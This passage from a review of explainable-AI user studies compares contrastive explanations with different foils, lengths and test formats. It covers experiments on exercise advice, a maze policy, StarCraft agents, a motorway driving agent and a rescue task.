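- no AI advice
- advice with an ordinary explanation
- advice contrasted with the predicted human choice
- advice contrasted with a random choice
- advice contrasted with the choice that the person had just made

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice improved their own decisions significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate while they had the system's help. This is some of the best evidence for contrastive explanations so far, because the groups were much larger than in the other studies and the ordinary explanations were a strong baseline.

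The evidence that the foil has to be a good one is weaker. People learned more from the predicted foil than from a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Using the person's own choice as the foil made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, even though that choice can't be a wrong guess. It also made people feel less competent, less autonomous and less connected to the AI than the predicted foil did. Buçinca and colleagues used one model for everybody and think that models fitted to individuals might do better. They measured only short-term learning.

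This experiment shows that people learned about exercise, which isn't the same as understanding the system. The fact that swimming spares the knees is useful whether or not the program relied on it. The maze experiment had the opposite limitation, since participants could learn only what Bob does, because his random rules were no use for anything else.

### Foil, length and test

The two experiments that tested contrast most directly, on exercise and on the maze, had opposite results, and their foils probably account for much of the difference. Most people have some idea of which exercise they would recommend, so an explanation that starts from that idea corrects a belief they already hold. Participants in the maze experiment had no belief about Bob to correct, and they also had to learn Alice's policy before they could understand the contrastive tree.

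The motorway study always used the agent's second-best action as the foil. Like the email sorter's runner-up folder, that action may not be the alternative the person expected. Amitai and colleagues mention letting users choose the foil as a possible next step.

The length of an explanation only partly explains the results. The detailed StarCraft answers did no better than the simple ones, and in Boggess and colleagues' rescue task people did far better once the researchers had filtered out irrelevant conditions. But on the motorway the longest explanation gave the best results. Extra information seems to help when it is relevant to the task. People trying to work out an agent's preferences could use both its expected rewards and its alternative path, whereas the smaller actions in the detailed StarCraft graph probably did little to distinguish one likely next move from another. In the maze,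 the contrastive tree was sometimes shorter on the screen, but people also had to remember a second policy, which the leaf count doesn't include.

Which explanation works best also depends on how people are tested. Participants in the maze study had the tree in front of them when they answered, so the study measured how quickly they could look things up in it. The StarCraft participants had to remember what they had learned and apply it to new clips. Half of their eight questions required them to combine causes from different explanations, and they did slightly worse on those. A complete policy is hard to beat when people can consult it. It may be much harder to remember than a single difference, but the maze study didn't test that.

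An explanation can help people on one test and be useless on another. "I had not detected a part" helps someone predict when the inspection robot will act, but not what it would gain by acting. Reward bars show the gain, but not what the robot must detect first. A study that gives people one of these explanations and tests them on what only the other covers will find that it doesn't work.

Most of these experiments also leave out the surprise that makes people ask "why not?" Their participants were watching unfamiliar agents for a small payment and had little reason to expect one action rather than another. The Whyline user who expected Pac to shrink, by contrast, was asking about a game she was making herself. Among the later studies, the exercise experiment comes closest to her situation, because its participants could have their own ideas about the right answer.
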